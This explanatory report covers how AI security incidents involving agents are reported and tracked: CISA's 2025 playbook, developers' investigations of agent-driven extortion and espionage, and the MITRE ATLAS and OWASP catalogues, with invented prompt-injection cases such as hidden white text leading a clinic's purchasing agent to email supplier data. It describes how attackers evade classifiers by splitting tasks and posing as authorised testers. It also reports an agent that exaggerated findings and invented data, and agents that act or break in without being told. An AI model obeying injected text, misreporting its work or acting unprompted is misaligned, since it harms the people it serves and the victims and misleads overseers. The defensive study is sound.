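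CISA worked through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership in which companies and agencies plan for and respond to attacks together. In 2024 the JCDC's AI branch held two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented attack. More than 50 experts attended the first, in June at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. According to SecurityWeek, they practised responding to incidents that threatened the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, another system it enabled or created, or information stored on either. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, hosted the second in San Francisco that autumn. It simulated an AI security incident aimed at the financial sector.

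In total, about 150 specialists took part in the meetings, which seem to have helped build trust as well as test procedures. Eric Wenger of the networking company Cisco told Axios (*Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*) that companies could look officials in the eye and judge whether they would use information as expected.

### The playbook of January 2025

The exercises led to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), the first US government procedure written specifically for sharing information about AI security incidents. CISA published it on 14 January 2025, six days before a change of administration. Contributors included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

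The playbook is mainly for JCDC partners, whether they develop AI, provide it or only use it. In quiet periods, CISA wants them to send trends, assessments and reports that they are about to publish. After an incident, or when they find a vulnerability, they either email a completed checklist to the JCDC or use CISA's encrypted web form and alert their JCDC contact. Organisations outside the partnership can email too, and CISA accepts incomplete reports.

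Suppose, as an invented example, that a bank's AI assistant reads an email with hidden instructions and forwards client files to an outsider. The bank's report might look like this:

| Part of the checklist | What CISA asks for | The bank's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Whether this is an incident, an attempted attack, scanning or suspicious activity; whether the source is direct; how certain it is | Confirmed incident, from the bank's own logs |
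| Detection | The way in, indicators and times | The sender's address; the domain that received the files; Tuesday, 9:14 |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that attackers are exploiting or that cause concern | The assistant obeys text in incoming mail |
| AI system | Model, version, developer and training data; any agent or copilot platform; connected software | The assistant's model and version; its mail and file tools |
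| Victims | Sector, location, number of users, data lost; outside systems the model may have had direct access to | 300 clients; the assistant could also reach a payment service |
| Wider impact | Spread to other systems, suppliers or critical infrastructure | None found |
| Mitigation | What the organisation has done | Outgoing mail now needs a person's approval |
| Attacker | Identity, confidence, tools, and techniques by their ATT&CK or ATLAS names | Unknown; prompt injection |
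| Technical data | The hostile prompt and the model's response | The email and the assistant's output |

Vulnerability reports use much the same list, plus the flaw's number in the public CVE catalogue if it has one. CISA wants any unpublished method of exploiting a flaw to be submitted through a separate form because such methods are sensitive. The first row also covers attempted attacks, so near misses can be reported.

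When a report arrives, CISA's staff combine it with others, check and analyse it, remove identifying details and add context. They then decide whether to warn possible victims, distribute ways of detecting the attack, publish an advisory, offer direct help or work with companies to act against the attacker's servers. In the bank's case, an obvious step would be to alert other organisations that use the same assistant.

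If the report's Traffic Light Protocol label allows it, CISA may share the information with companies, other federal agencies, state and local governments, and foreign partners. If the bank marked everything red, CISA could not pass the warning to other banks without permission.

The procedure is entirely voluntary. A company can stay silent without penalty, and CISA does not promise any particular response. The playbook does not replace existing legal duties, so a bank that must notify its regulator still has to do so. The 2015 Act protects shared information only if it counts as a threat indicator or a defensive measure, and some checklist answers may not qualify.

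### Where agents outgrew it

CISA and its partners considered AI agents mostly as targets. The questions about agent platforms, connected systems and hostile prompts suit the bank's case very well, as they would have suited the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's assistant. The playbook shares its definition of an incident with NIST, the US standards institute. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides from May 2026, ties that definition to cases in which AI is the "victim or target".

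The playbook does not fit misuse well. In the invented hospital case, developer A's agent wrote the thieves' program exactly as they asked, and nobody had attacked the agent. Developer A could have sent CISA its list of forty targets, but it had no AI incident as the playbook defines one, and the checklist has no item for the customer accounts behind an attack. This mattered less while attackers used models mainly for translation and small scripts. By March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described attackers using AI throughout an attack. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists a case from June in which attackers had several agents collect attack techniques from security research and test malicious code against different security products.

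The playbook fits worst when an agent breaks into a system without being told to. The checklist has a part on the "malicious actor", but none on the legitimate instructions and permissions an agent's owner gave it. NIST, NSA and CISA filled this gap in their October 2026 guide. The guide defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or security measures, although neither the operator nor an attacker directed it to. Its advice for such incidents includes notifying the government.

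CISA's playbook also separates security from safety, which is hard to do with agents. It excludes "AI safety topics", including risks to life, health, property and the environment, and leaves organisations to handle those under their own procedures. An agent that enters a water utility's control system and changes a setting causes a security incident and a safety problem at once. Staff following the playbook would report the break-in to CISA and the danger to the water supply elsewhere.

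CISA promised regular updates, but does not appear to have revised or withdrawn the playbook. The agency's website labels the press release as archived and outdated, but that label does not apply to the playbook. Nelson's slides show that NIST staff still referred to the playbook in May 2026. That same month, CISA (2026) put its advice on adopting agents in separate joint guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate. NIST is also planning new guidance. Its *AI incident response sketching problem space* includes misuse and malfunction among its scenarios, but the first work it proposes is again about attacks on AI.

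CISA does not seem to have published a count of the reports it received through the procedure, so it is harder to tell how much companies use it. The agency's position has also weakened. Republican leaders in the Senate were already calling for CISA's abolition when the playbook came out, and its director left six days later. In November 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from public discussion of the new task force, and that experts thought its absence could hamper work with critical infrastructure operators.

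## How developers detected and tracked misuse of agents, from August 2025

Little of what companies report to CISA becomes public, so the best evidence of how people misuse agents comes from developers' accounts of their own investigations. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft described people who used a model for advice. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had an agent carry out much of a break-in.

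### How an investigation starts

A large developer handles too many conversations for its staff to read, so software screens them first. This software is usually a classifier, a model that scores a request or a session for signs of one kind of misuse, such as writing malicious software. If the score is high, the system may block the request or flag the account for an investigator.

Attackers get around classifiers by splitting a job into separate requests. In the invented hospital case, a request to test one file-transfer server looks like a security consultant's ordinary work. Requests to test the servers of forty unrelated hospitals look much more suspicious, but only if a system analyses them together. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) therefore favours examining an actor's behaviour over time rather than single exchanges with the model.

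A classifier also tends to miss kinds of misuse it wasn't trained to find. Anthropic looks for these with Clio, a tool that groups and summarises conversations so that analysts can see how people use its model, Claude, without reading every chat. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), Clio led investigators to a Russian-speaking malware developer. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a scanning service, within two hours of Claude writing the code, which suggests that someone was already using the malware.

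Investigators also search the records by hand, starting from a guess about what an attacker would do. Anthropic found two of its most serious cases of 2025 this way: the August extortion case and a Chinese actor who used Claude in a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and other targets. Anthropic did not say when it noticed the second actor, but its automated checks had probably missed the campaign for months.

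Developers also get leads from outside their own companies. In October 2024 a North Korean group opened four accounts with Anthropic, using internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic's software banned two of the accounts immediately, and the group abandoned the others without typing a prompt. The indicators reported by other companies clearly protected Anthropic's service, but they may not have protected anyone else, since the group's wider campaign went on to infect more than 140 victims.

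### Linking accounts and naming the attacker

After finding a suspicious account, investigators look for others that belong to the same people. The accounts may share a payment card, phone number or IP address, or their prompts may mention the same server. Even a shared card can be misleading, because criminals use stolen ones, so investigators look for several links, as in the hospital case.

Attackers' habits are another clue, and are harder to change than an address. In February 2026, OpenAI recognised a scam network that it had first described in 2025. Some attackers also document their own methods. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts in an influence campaign that asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that revealed their security precautions.

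Stolen API keys undermine much of the work of detecting and tracking misuse. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a paid AI account, and anyone using a stolen one appears in the developer's records as its owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a political hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and switched between them to blend in with their owners' traffic. The payment details would have led investigators to the victims, and banning the accounts would have cut off innocent customers who needed a warning and a new key.

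Attribution means working out who is behind the accounts. Showing that one group controls several accounts is usually easier than showing where its members live, and showing who gives them orders is harder still. Analysts commonly rate their confidence as low, moderate or high, depending on the quality of the evidence and whether separate sources agree. Anthropic gives each group a number with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", so it can track the group without knowing its real identity.

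Developers express much of their uncertainty about who is responsible through their wording. Anthropic's 2026 report describes one group, GTG-20006, as "consistent with public reporting" that linked it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to Russian intelligence, which is a weaker claim than an independent identification. Anthropic placed another group, GTG-10007, "likely" in the Chinese city of Changsha and identified two members as undergraduates. It called the group's work espionage, and the group did collect material on foreign governments. But its hands-on break-ins mostly targeted victims inside China, so it is uncertain whether its members worked for the state, a company or themselves.

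An attacker's skill once helped with such judgements, because only well-funded groups could run large and complicated operations. Anthropic no longer considers skill a reliable sign, because a lone attacker with agents can now do work that used to take a team.

### Bans and warnings

After identifying the accounts involved, a developer bans them and then warns the targets. Like developer A in the hospital case, it may have a list of targets without knowing which ones the attacker got into. It might tell a hospital that someone tried to break into its file-transfer server on Saturday and ask it to check the logs. The developer would learn from the hospital's answer whether the attack had worked.

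Police and security agencies need different information, including who held the accounts, and the law limits how much a developer may hand over. Anthropic's reports usually mention sharing with authorities, partners and victims "where appropriate", without giving the number of notices or how quickly they were sent.

Finally, the developer uses the case to improve its detection. After finding North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false identities, Anthropic improved its tools for matching outside indicators against activity on its own service. It had learned of many of their accounts from public reports and found more through private intelligence sharing.

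### The extortion case of August 2025

The criminal in Anthropic's August report used Claude Code, an agent that writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. They may have attacked at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. A file of standing instructions for the agent described its user as an authorised security tester.

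Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped steal passwords and sorted the stolen files. It also analysed the victims' finances to estimate how much each might pay, and wrote ransom notes to match, with demands from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' data rather than encrypting it, which is what ransomware gangs usually do.

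Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity and gave technical indicators to "key partners", whom it did not name. The report contains few details that a hospital that was not one of these partners could have used to search its own systems for this attacker. It also does not give the number of victims that paid.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

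In mid-September, Anthropic detected a larger operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, but does not present the evidence for this. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

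The attackers again posed as security professionals doing defensive tests. Their software broke each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so that each task looked legitimate by itself. A person chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. In one example from the report, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval.

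Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed and volume of requests, which reached several operations per second, far faster than a person can type. This is convincing evidence that software was driving the attack, but the percentage is less reliable. Anthropic did not explain how it counted a unit of work, and it could not see what the operators did away from Claude. The percentage doesn't seem to measure time either. In the example above, the person accounted for at most 14% of the combined time (10 minutes out of 70) and possibly under 1%.

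The agent also frequently exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented data, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to spend time checking its results. These errors make investigation harder too, because the developer's records contain the agent's own reports of success. The "handful" of confirmed intrusions therefore deserves more trust than any count based on the agent's notes.

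The group's sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it, but Anthropic did not say whether the classifier it had begun building in August played a part. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and contacting victims and authorities. It published the report on 13 November, about two months after detection. It had also taken about two months to publish the extortion case, which it later said it had found in June. In both cases, private warnings went out before publication.

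### The dispute over missing indicators

The November report contains no internet addresses, domains or file fingerprints. Security researchers objected that defenders had nothing to compare with their logs and that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. The omission was awkward because the report ends by calling for more threat sharing across the industry.

Anthropic's main defence is that it shared information privately. With only about 30 targets, direct notices would reach the people who most needed them and could give each one more detail than a public list. But direct notices reach only the targets the developer knows about. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, and those teams may have worked without Claude. If the group used the same servers against other organisations, those organisations had no public list to check their records against.

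The indicators might also have been of little use. The group relied mainly on ordinary open-source testing tools, so a list of those tools' fingerprints would have flagged honest testers as well. The addresses of the attackers' servers would have been two months old by November, and the earlier studies of threat feeds give good reason not to block traffic based on old addresses. But a company could still have searched its September logs for those addresses and learned that it had been a victim.

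Publishing a list can also show attackers which of their machines investigators know about. That matters most during an investigation. By November the group had lost its accounts and knew Anthropic had noticed it, but it may not have known how much else Anthropic had found.

On balance, the critics were right that Anthropic should have published more, though the harm was probably modest if its private notices were prompt. Anthropic's later practice supports the critics. In September 2026 it published indicators for five of the six groups it profiled in its section on cyber attacks, all except GTG-10007. These included addresses the attackers had connected from and places where they had stored stolen data.

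Publishing the addresses attackers used answers only the complaint about usefulness. A company can use them to check whether someone attacked it, but not whether an agent did most of the work or who was paying the attackers. When the September report came out, The National (2026) quoted an X user who still complained that Anthropic's claims could not be verified. An independent reviewer with access to the account records could settle much of this without the developer publishing its customers' prompts.

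### What the 2026 reports added

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cyber cases show how far the methods of the previous autumn had spread:

| Group | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Scale | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Agents rewrote malicious software when security products detected it |
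| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | One affiliate took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company | Attackers used one victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack others |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators | About 50 organisations targeted | One automated search produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month |
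| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | The actor wanted an unreleased Claude model and failed to get it |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political hacker | 42 targets, at least 14 of them entered | The whole campaign ran on stolen keys |

In 2025 a state-backed group had to build its own software to coordinate many agents. By 2026, some attackers were using free public tools that did much the same. The attacks still relied mostly on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems. This agrees with CISA's judgement that the tools had changed the pace of attacks more than the techniques.

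People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results. Anthropic also cautioned that more autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. A count of "autonomous attacks" would therefore be a poor guide to how much damage attackers do.

In the Russian case, agents repeatedly tested the group's malware against security products and changed it until none of them detected it. For defenders who rely on file fingerprints, a new fingerprint might then stop working within hours.

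Google can compare activity on its own models with evidence from victims, because it owns Mandiant, a company that investigates computer break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported in November 2025 that attackers had begun to deploy malicious software that used AI to change its behaviour while running. The group's February 2026 update still emphasised attackers' productivity gains in tasks such as researching targets and writing fraudulent messages. By May, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale".

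The May findings included an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Google said in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it believed the attacker had developed the exploit with AI and planned to use it widely. It was the first such case Google had identified, and Google's discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack.

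The cases of September 2026 involved agents more directly. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes attackers who used agents to take over a cloud resource, then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. SecurityBrief reported another case, in which an intruder got into a victim's cloud account, switched on AI services there and asked for more computing power. As with stolen API keys, the attacker's AI use is then billed to the victim and appears under the victim's name.

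In its report of 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers were moving to autonomous frameworks of several agents. Mancini (2026), in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, relayed the company's description of systems that study software updates, work out which flaw each one fixed and build an attack on it "without human involvement". Google said attackers had reached a stage of autonomy that still involves at least one human operator, so the headline is somewhat stronger than the finding. Google also used the announcement to promote its own AI security products, which is a reason to read the slogans with care but not to dismiss the cases.

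Google changed its emphasis months after Anthropic's espionage case. Attackers may have adopted agents at different times on different services, or the two companies may have looked for different things. A defender who read only one company's reports would have misjudged when attackers adopted agents.

OpenAI's 2026 reports cover scams and influence campaigns as well as hacking. In August, for example, it banned Russian accounts that had used ChatGPT to promote pro-Russian stories and a fake index of national "sovereignty" (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), from February, has a more important finding for sharing threat intelligence, which is that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of the same operation.

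In July 2026 Microsoft described CaptiveCrunch, its name for a method of stealing data and delivering malicious software through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic's September report linked the same method to GTG-20006, whose members had used Claude throughout their operations. A reader of both reports could connect the attack on hotel guests to the group's wider work against Ukraine. It is not publicly known whether the two companies shared information before publishing.

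### Misuse that nobody detected

These reports describe only attackers whom developers detected. Anthropic calls its 2026 cases the most notable and novel it found, rather than typical ones, so they cannot show how common misuse is or whether it is rising. A developer that doubled its team of investigators might report twice as many cases even if the amount of misuse stayed the same.

The sample probably overrepresents attackers who are easy to detect. The espionage group made thousands of requests at its peak, and its sustained activity drew attention. An attacker who asked for a little help each week, from a different account each time, would be much harder to notice. Anthropic reported no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or on its Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. The safeguards may have worked, attackers may have found the older models sufficient, or Anthropic may have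 missed malicious activity.

Developers could estimate how many malicious groups they miss with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose a developer's classifiers find 40 malicious groups in a year and outside tips identify 20, of which 10 are on both lists. The classifiers caught half of the groups in the tips. If they also caught half of all groups, there were about 80. The two lists together contain 50, so both methods missed about 30. This estimate assumes that the two methods work independently. If both mostly catch groups that are easy to notice, the true number missed is higher. The developers' reports do not give the overlap needed to calculate the estimate.

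They do not give error rates for honest users either. A developer that banned everyone who looked suspicious would catch more attackers, but would also ban honest security testers. To judge whether a classifier works well, a reader needs to know both how often it catches attackers and how often it wrongly flags honest users.

A developer also cannot see how attackers use models on other companies' servers or on the attackers' own machines. Anthropic acknowledged in November 2025 that it could see only the use of Claude, but suggested that the case probably reflected how attackers used other advanced models. That was a reasonable guess, and later reports from Google and OpenAI make it more plausible, but Anthropic could not establish it from its own data.

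Investigators can also attribute an attack to the wrong model. GTG-50021, a group in the 2026 report, sold what it called discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole their Anthropic login details. A victim who traced an attack to one of those customers might have blamed Claude, but Anthropic would have found no record of the requests.

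Bans may also make the record less complete. An attacker who loses several accounts has a reason to switch to a downloaded model, especially as those models improve. The developer would then see fewer malicious accounts, and its reports could show misuse falling while the attacks continued.

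## Recording agent threats in a shared format, 2025 to 2026

Developers publish most of their findings about misuse as prose, which software cannot easily compare with a hospital's log or another developer's records. A structured record makes the comparison possible, but older formats describe attacks on ordinary computers. If an agent is the attacker or the victim, the recipient also needs to know which model the agent ran on, which tools it could use, what text it read and what it then did.

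### Why techniques outlast indicators

Attackers can replace addresses and files within hours, but they usually take much longer to find new ways of attacking. In a talk listed in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, Brian Donohue of the security firm Red Canary argued that attackers have mostly relied on the same few techniques for years.

Anthropic found a similar pattern among people who misused Claude. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched 13,873 actions by 832 banned accounts to ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of attack techniques. The most common techniques, such as writing malware and disguising files, changed little between March 2025 and March 2026. The method may exaggerate this stability, because analysts who fit every action into an existing category are unlikely to discover a new one.

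ATT&CK did have a gap in its coverage of agents. GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign of September 2025, scored 100, the maximum, on Anthropic's risk scale. Yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts with medium scores. Guru and colleagues thought the group stood out because of its software, which let Claude chain the techniques together with little human involvement. In June 2026 ATT&CK had no technique number for this kind of chaining, and Anthropic was discussing the problem with MITRE. The ATT&CK release of 13 October 2026 added "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), along with an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

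### ATLAS and its agent techniques

MITRE lists attacks on AI systems in ATLAS, a separate catalogue with the same layout as ATT&CK. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the training site CyberDefenders, counts about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. ATLAS groups the techniques under 16 goals an attacker might have, two of which are not in ATT&CK: gaining access to a model, and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a copy to practise on.

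MITRE added the first agent-specific techniques to ATLAS in September 2025. Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, helped write 14 of them, counting sub-techniques. One covers stealing data through a tool the agent already has, such as email. In *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory, or in a conversation it will reread, so that they keep affecting what it does.

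MITRE has since added more entries. In *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, an attacker places malicious content on the victim's own system, where one of the agent's tools will find it. *AI Agent Clickbait* covers web pages that lead a browsing agent to click a button or to copy and run harmful code.

Some of MITRE's entries are very similar. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers cases where an attacker alters a tool the agent already uses, while *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers cases where the agent calls a tool that was poisoned before it arrived. Two analysts could easily file the same case under different numbers, and a search for either number would miss the other analyst's report.

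Outsiders can propose techniques, countermeasures and case studies, and MITRE decides what to include. Each technique has a maturity grade, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced. A technique is "feasible" if researchers have made it work in a study, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an authorised test on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A company with little time can start with the realized techniques. The grade doesn't measure how common a technique is, because one real case is enough for the top grade.

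*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to ATLAS. During the project, ATLAS moved to monthly releases. The project also produced a faster procedure for analysing new incidents. In February 2026, for instance, MITRE studied incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that the team mapped each attack step by step to find "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these could stop several different attacks.

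Sixteen organisations contributed to the project, mostly security companies, banks and other large users of AI. They included Microsoft but not Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The project therefore probably drew more on the experience of companies that defend AI systems than on developers' account records.

ATLAS also assumes an attacker, so it has no place for an agent that breaks into a system without being told to.

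### The OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its list of common flaws in websites, does have a category for such agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced its ten entries in December 2025:

| Entry | What goes wrong | Case named in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text gives the agent a new goal | EchoLeak |
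| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent go beyond its role | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent connects to a poisoned component | A GitHub connector |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT |
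| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | A false memory changes later behaviour | Google's Gemini |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through automated systems | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A persuasive explanation gets a person to approve harm | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent conceals things or acts on its own | Replit, a coding service |

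Volunteers in OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative maintain the list. Hundreds of people contributed to it, and a board with members from NIST, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the Alan Turing Institute reviewed it. The announcement describes the risks as "not theoretical", but it names a case for only six of the ten.

These ten labels help a company check its own design, but they are too broad to show that two attacks are related, since thousands of unrelated incidents could share ASI01. So OWASP also keeps a public tracker of individual exploits and incidents, and anyone can propose additions. The GitHub user ppcvote (2026), in *ASI Tracker*, proposed three cases involving cryptocurrency agents because the existing entries mostly covered programming tools and general-purpose agents. An open tracker can fill such gaps quickly, but its quality depends on how carefully volunteers check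 each proposal.

### STIX, CVE numbers and incident databases

ATLAS and OWASP provide terms for describing agent threats, and STIX, the standard format for threat records, can carry those terms between machines. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* notes that the ATLAS catalogue is available in STIX. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, publishes ATLAS labels for users of the sharing platform MISP, so an analyst can already label an ordinary threat record with an agent technique.

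The details of an agent are harder to fit into STIX. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) proposed extending STIX with fields for AI threats such as prompt injection patterns and attempts to poison models. OASIS, the body that maintains STIX, drafted a policy for creating and approving extensions in March 2025. A company can write its own extension, but other companies' software will usually ignore the extra fields until its makers add support for them. Converting findings into each channel's format is another obstacle, named by 7 of 18 participants in *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a study of AI in threat intelligence.

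McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, offers the most detailed set of fields. McHugh, who works for the security company Preamble, divides an injection into seven parts:

- the innocent-looking content that carries it;
- how it reaches the model;
- how the attacker hides it;
- how it interrupts the original task;
- whether it overcomes the model's refusals or just uses permissions the agent already has;
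- what it tells the agent to do;
- how the results get back to the attacker.

In August 2026, McHugh still listed a STIX extension for these fields as a next step. The paper gives rules for applying the labels but does not test whether two analysts would apply them the same way.

The CVE Program numbers each publicly known software flaw so that security teams can tell whether two warnings describe the same one. EchoLeak has a number, CVE-2025-32711, but prompt injection in general does not, because it is not a flaw in any single product. The security company Zafran says that AI-specific weaknesses have no equivalent of CVE numbers, so researchers describe the same weakness in different ways. The CVE Program has had a working group on AI since August 2024.

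By 2026 the program's more urgent concern was the number of ordinary flaws that AI was finding. Participants in a July forum described heavier workloads at every stage, from checking reports to fixing the flaws (CVE Program, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cited an estimate of 174 new CVE numbers a day, up from 132 in 2025. In a pilot, the program tells AI researchers who assign these numbers not to give one to a flaw that matters only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation.

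Incident databases cover failures as well as attacks, but usually lack technical evidence. Ezell and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, AVID and the OECD's monitor lacked activity logs and details of the AI system and its tools. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor take their cases from news articles, and journalists seldom have such records. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an online index, links more than 7,000 public cases to ATLAS and the OWASP lists. This makes the cases easier to search, but the index cannot include evidence that was never published. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) concludes that finding patterns across incidents requires a common taxonomy and reporting system.

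### One incident as a shared record

Suppose a dental clinic asks its AI purchasing agent to find the cheapest gloves. The agent opens a page that a criminal built to look like a supplier's. White text on the white background offers agents a discount in return for the clinic's list of suppliers. The agent finds the list on the clinic's shared drive and emails it to the address on the page. The criminal can now send the clinic convincing fake invoices.

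A record of this invented incident might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Developer A's model, version of 4 August, inside purchasing software 3.2 | Developer; the clinic names the software |
| Settings | The agent's standing instructions; how random its output is | Developer |
| Task | Find the cheapest gloves | Clinic |
| Tools and permissions | Web browser; read access to the shared drive; email without human approval | Clinic |
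| Trigger | Hidden text that asks for the supplier list | Developer, from the text that reached the model |
| Observed actions | 10:02 opened the page; 10:03 opened the list; 10:04 emailed it | Developer, from tool calls; clinic, from its mail log |
| Outcome | Bank details of 212 suppliers leaked; no false invoices yet | Clinic |
| Replays | The agent sent the list in 17 of 50 | Developer |
| Indicators | The page's domain; the receiving email address; dates of use | Clinic; the agency adds later dates |
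| Technique | ATLAS: prompt injection, then data theft through the agent's own tool. OWASP: ASI01. CVE: none | Agency |
| Attacker | Unknown; the same email address appears in two other reports | Agency |
| Confidence | High that the hidden text caused the leak; low about who wrote it | Developer for the cause; agency for the author |
| TLP label | Amber for the clinic's name and file; green for the rest | Clinic and developer, each for its own fields |

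On its own, the clinic might report only that its agent had emailed a file to a stranger. Anyone who visited the page would see nothing odd, and the criminal may already have taken it down. The developer can see the hidden text but may not know what the file contained or whether the clinic had approved the email. Only the agency knows of the other two victims.

The maker of the purchasing software, a fourth company, may hold some of the evidence, because it probably wrote the standing instructions and may store the tool calls. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agents' security among developers, the companies that offer agents to users, outside hosts, toolmakers and users. The clinic's record would need contributions from each of these parties that held evidence.

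The shared version should leave out some of this evidence. Ezell and colleagues recommend that reports include the exact versions, the non-sensitive settings, basic facts about the tools and, at most, redacted logs. The developer would keep the full logs for investigators who ask. The model's written reasoning could help explain why it obeyed the page, but it does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. The record should therefore list what the agent did and present its stated reasons as weaker evidence.

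Ordinary STIX can hold much of the clinic's record. The model's name and version, for example, fit in the existing software object. STIX also allows different TLP labels on different parts of a record. It has no standard place for the agent's permissions or the replay results, so these would have to go into an extension or a free-text note. A person can read a free-text note, but a program can't easily search such notes for every incident in which an agent could send email without approval.

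The entries would differ for other agent threats. For misuse, the trigger would be the criminal's own prompts, and the developer would add details of the accounts. When an agent breaks into a system unprompted, the attacker field stays empty, and the task and permissions become the most important evidence.

### The signature problem

One objection is that another company could not use the record. The clinic's agent may follow the page's instructions one day and ignore them the next, and the criminal can reword the text for every visitor, so there is no fixed signature to look for. McHugh accepts that many wordings can lead a model to the same action, which makes a list of known attack texts a weak defence.

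Investigators who can't reproduce a failure exactly can still measure how often it happens. To do so, they need the same model version, the same settings and a copy of the page, so all three are worth saving. In the invented case, the agent failed in 34% of replays. At that rate, ten replays would include at least one failure about 98% of the time.

Checking a repair takes more replays. Suppose the developer changes the model and the failure rate falls to 4%. Ten replays would then show no failures about two-thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), and the developer might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone. The developer would need 74 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A 4% rate is still useful to a criminal, since a page that 1,000 such agents visited would hijack about 40 of them. McHugh therefore recommends recording a range of success rates instead of a yes or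 no.

Signatures still catch some attacks. According to ATT&CK's text, as reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, some attackers hide prompt injections in invisible characters, which a scanner can find regardless of the message's wording. That check would miss the same request written in visible text and worded like normal business correspondence.

A behavioural rule is based on what the agent does. The clinic could raise an alarm whenever an agent reads an outside web page, opens an unrelated internal file and then sends that file to a new address. This would work however the criminal worded the text, but it would also produce false alarms, because a purchasing agent has good reasons to write to new suppliers. The clinic could reduce them by requiring approval only when the attachment contains bank details.

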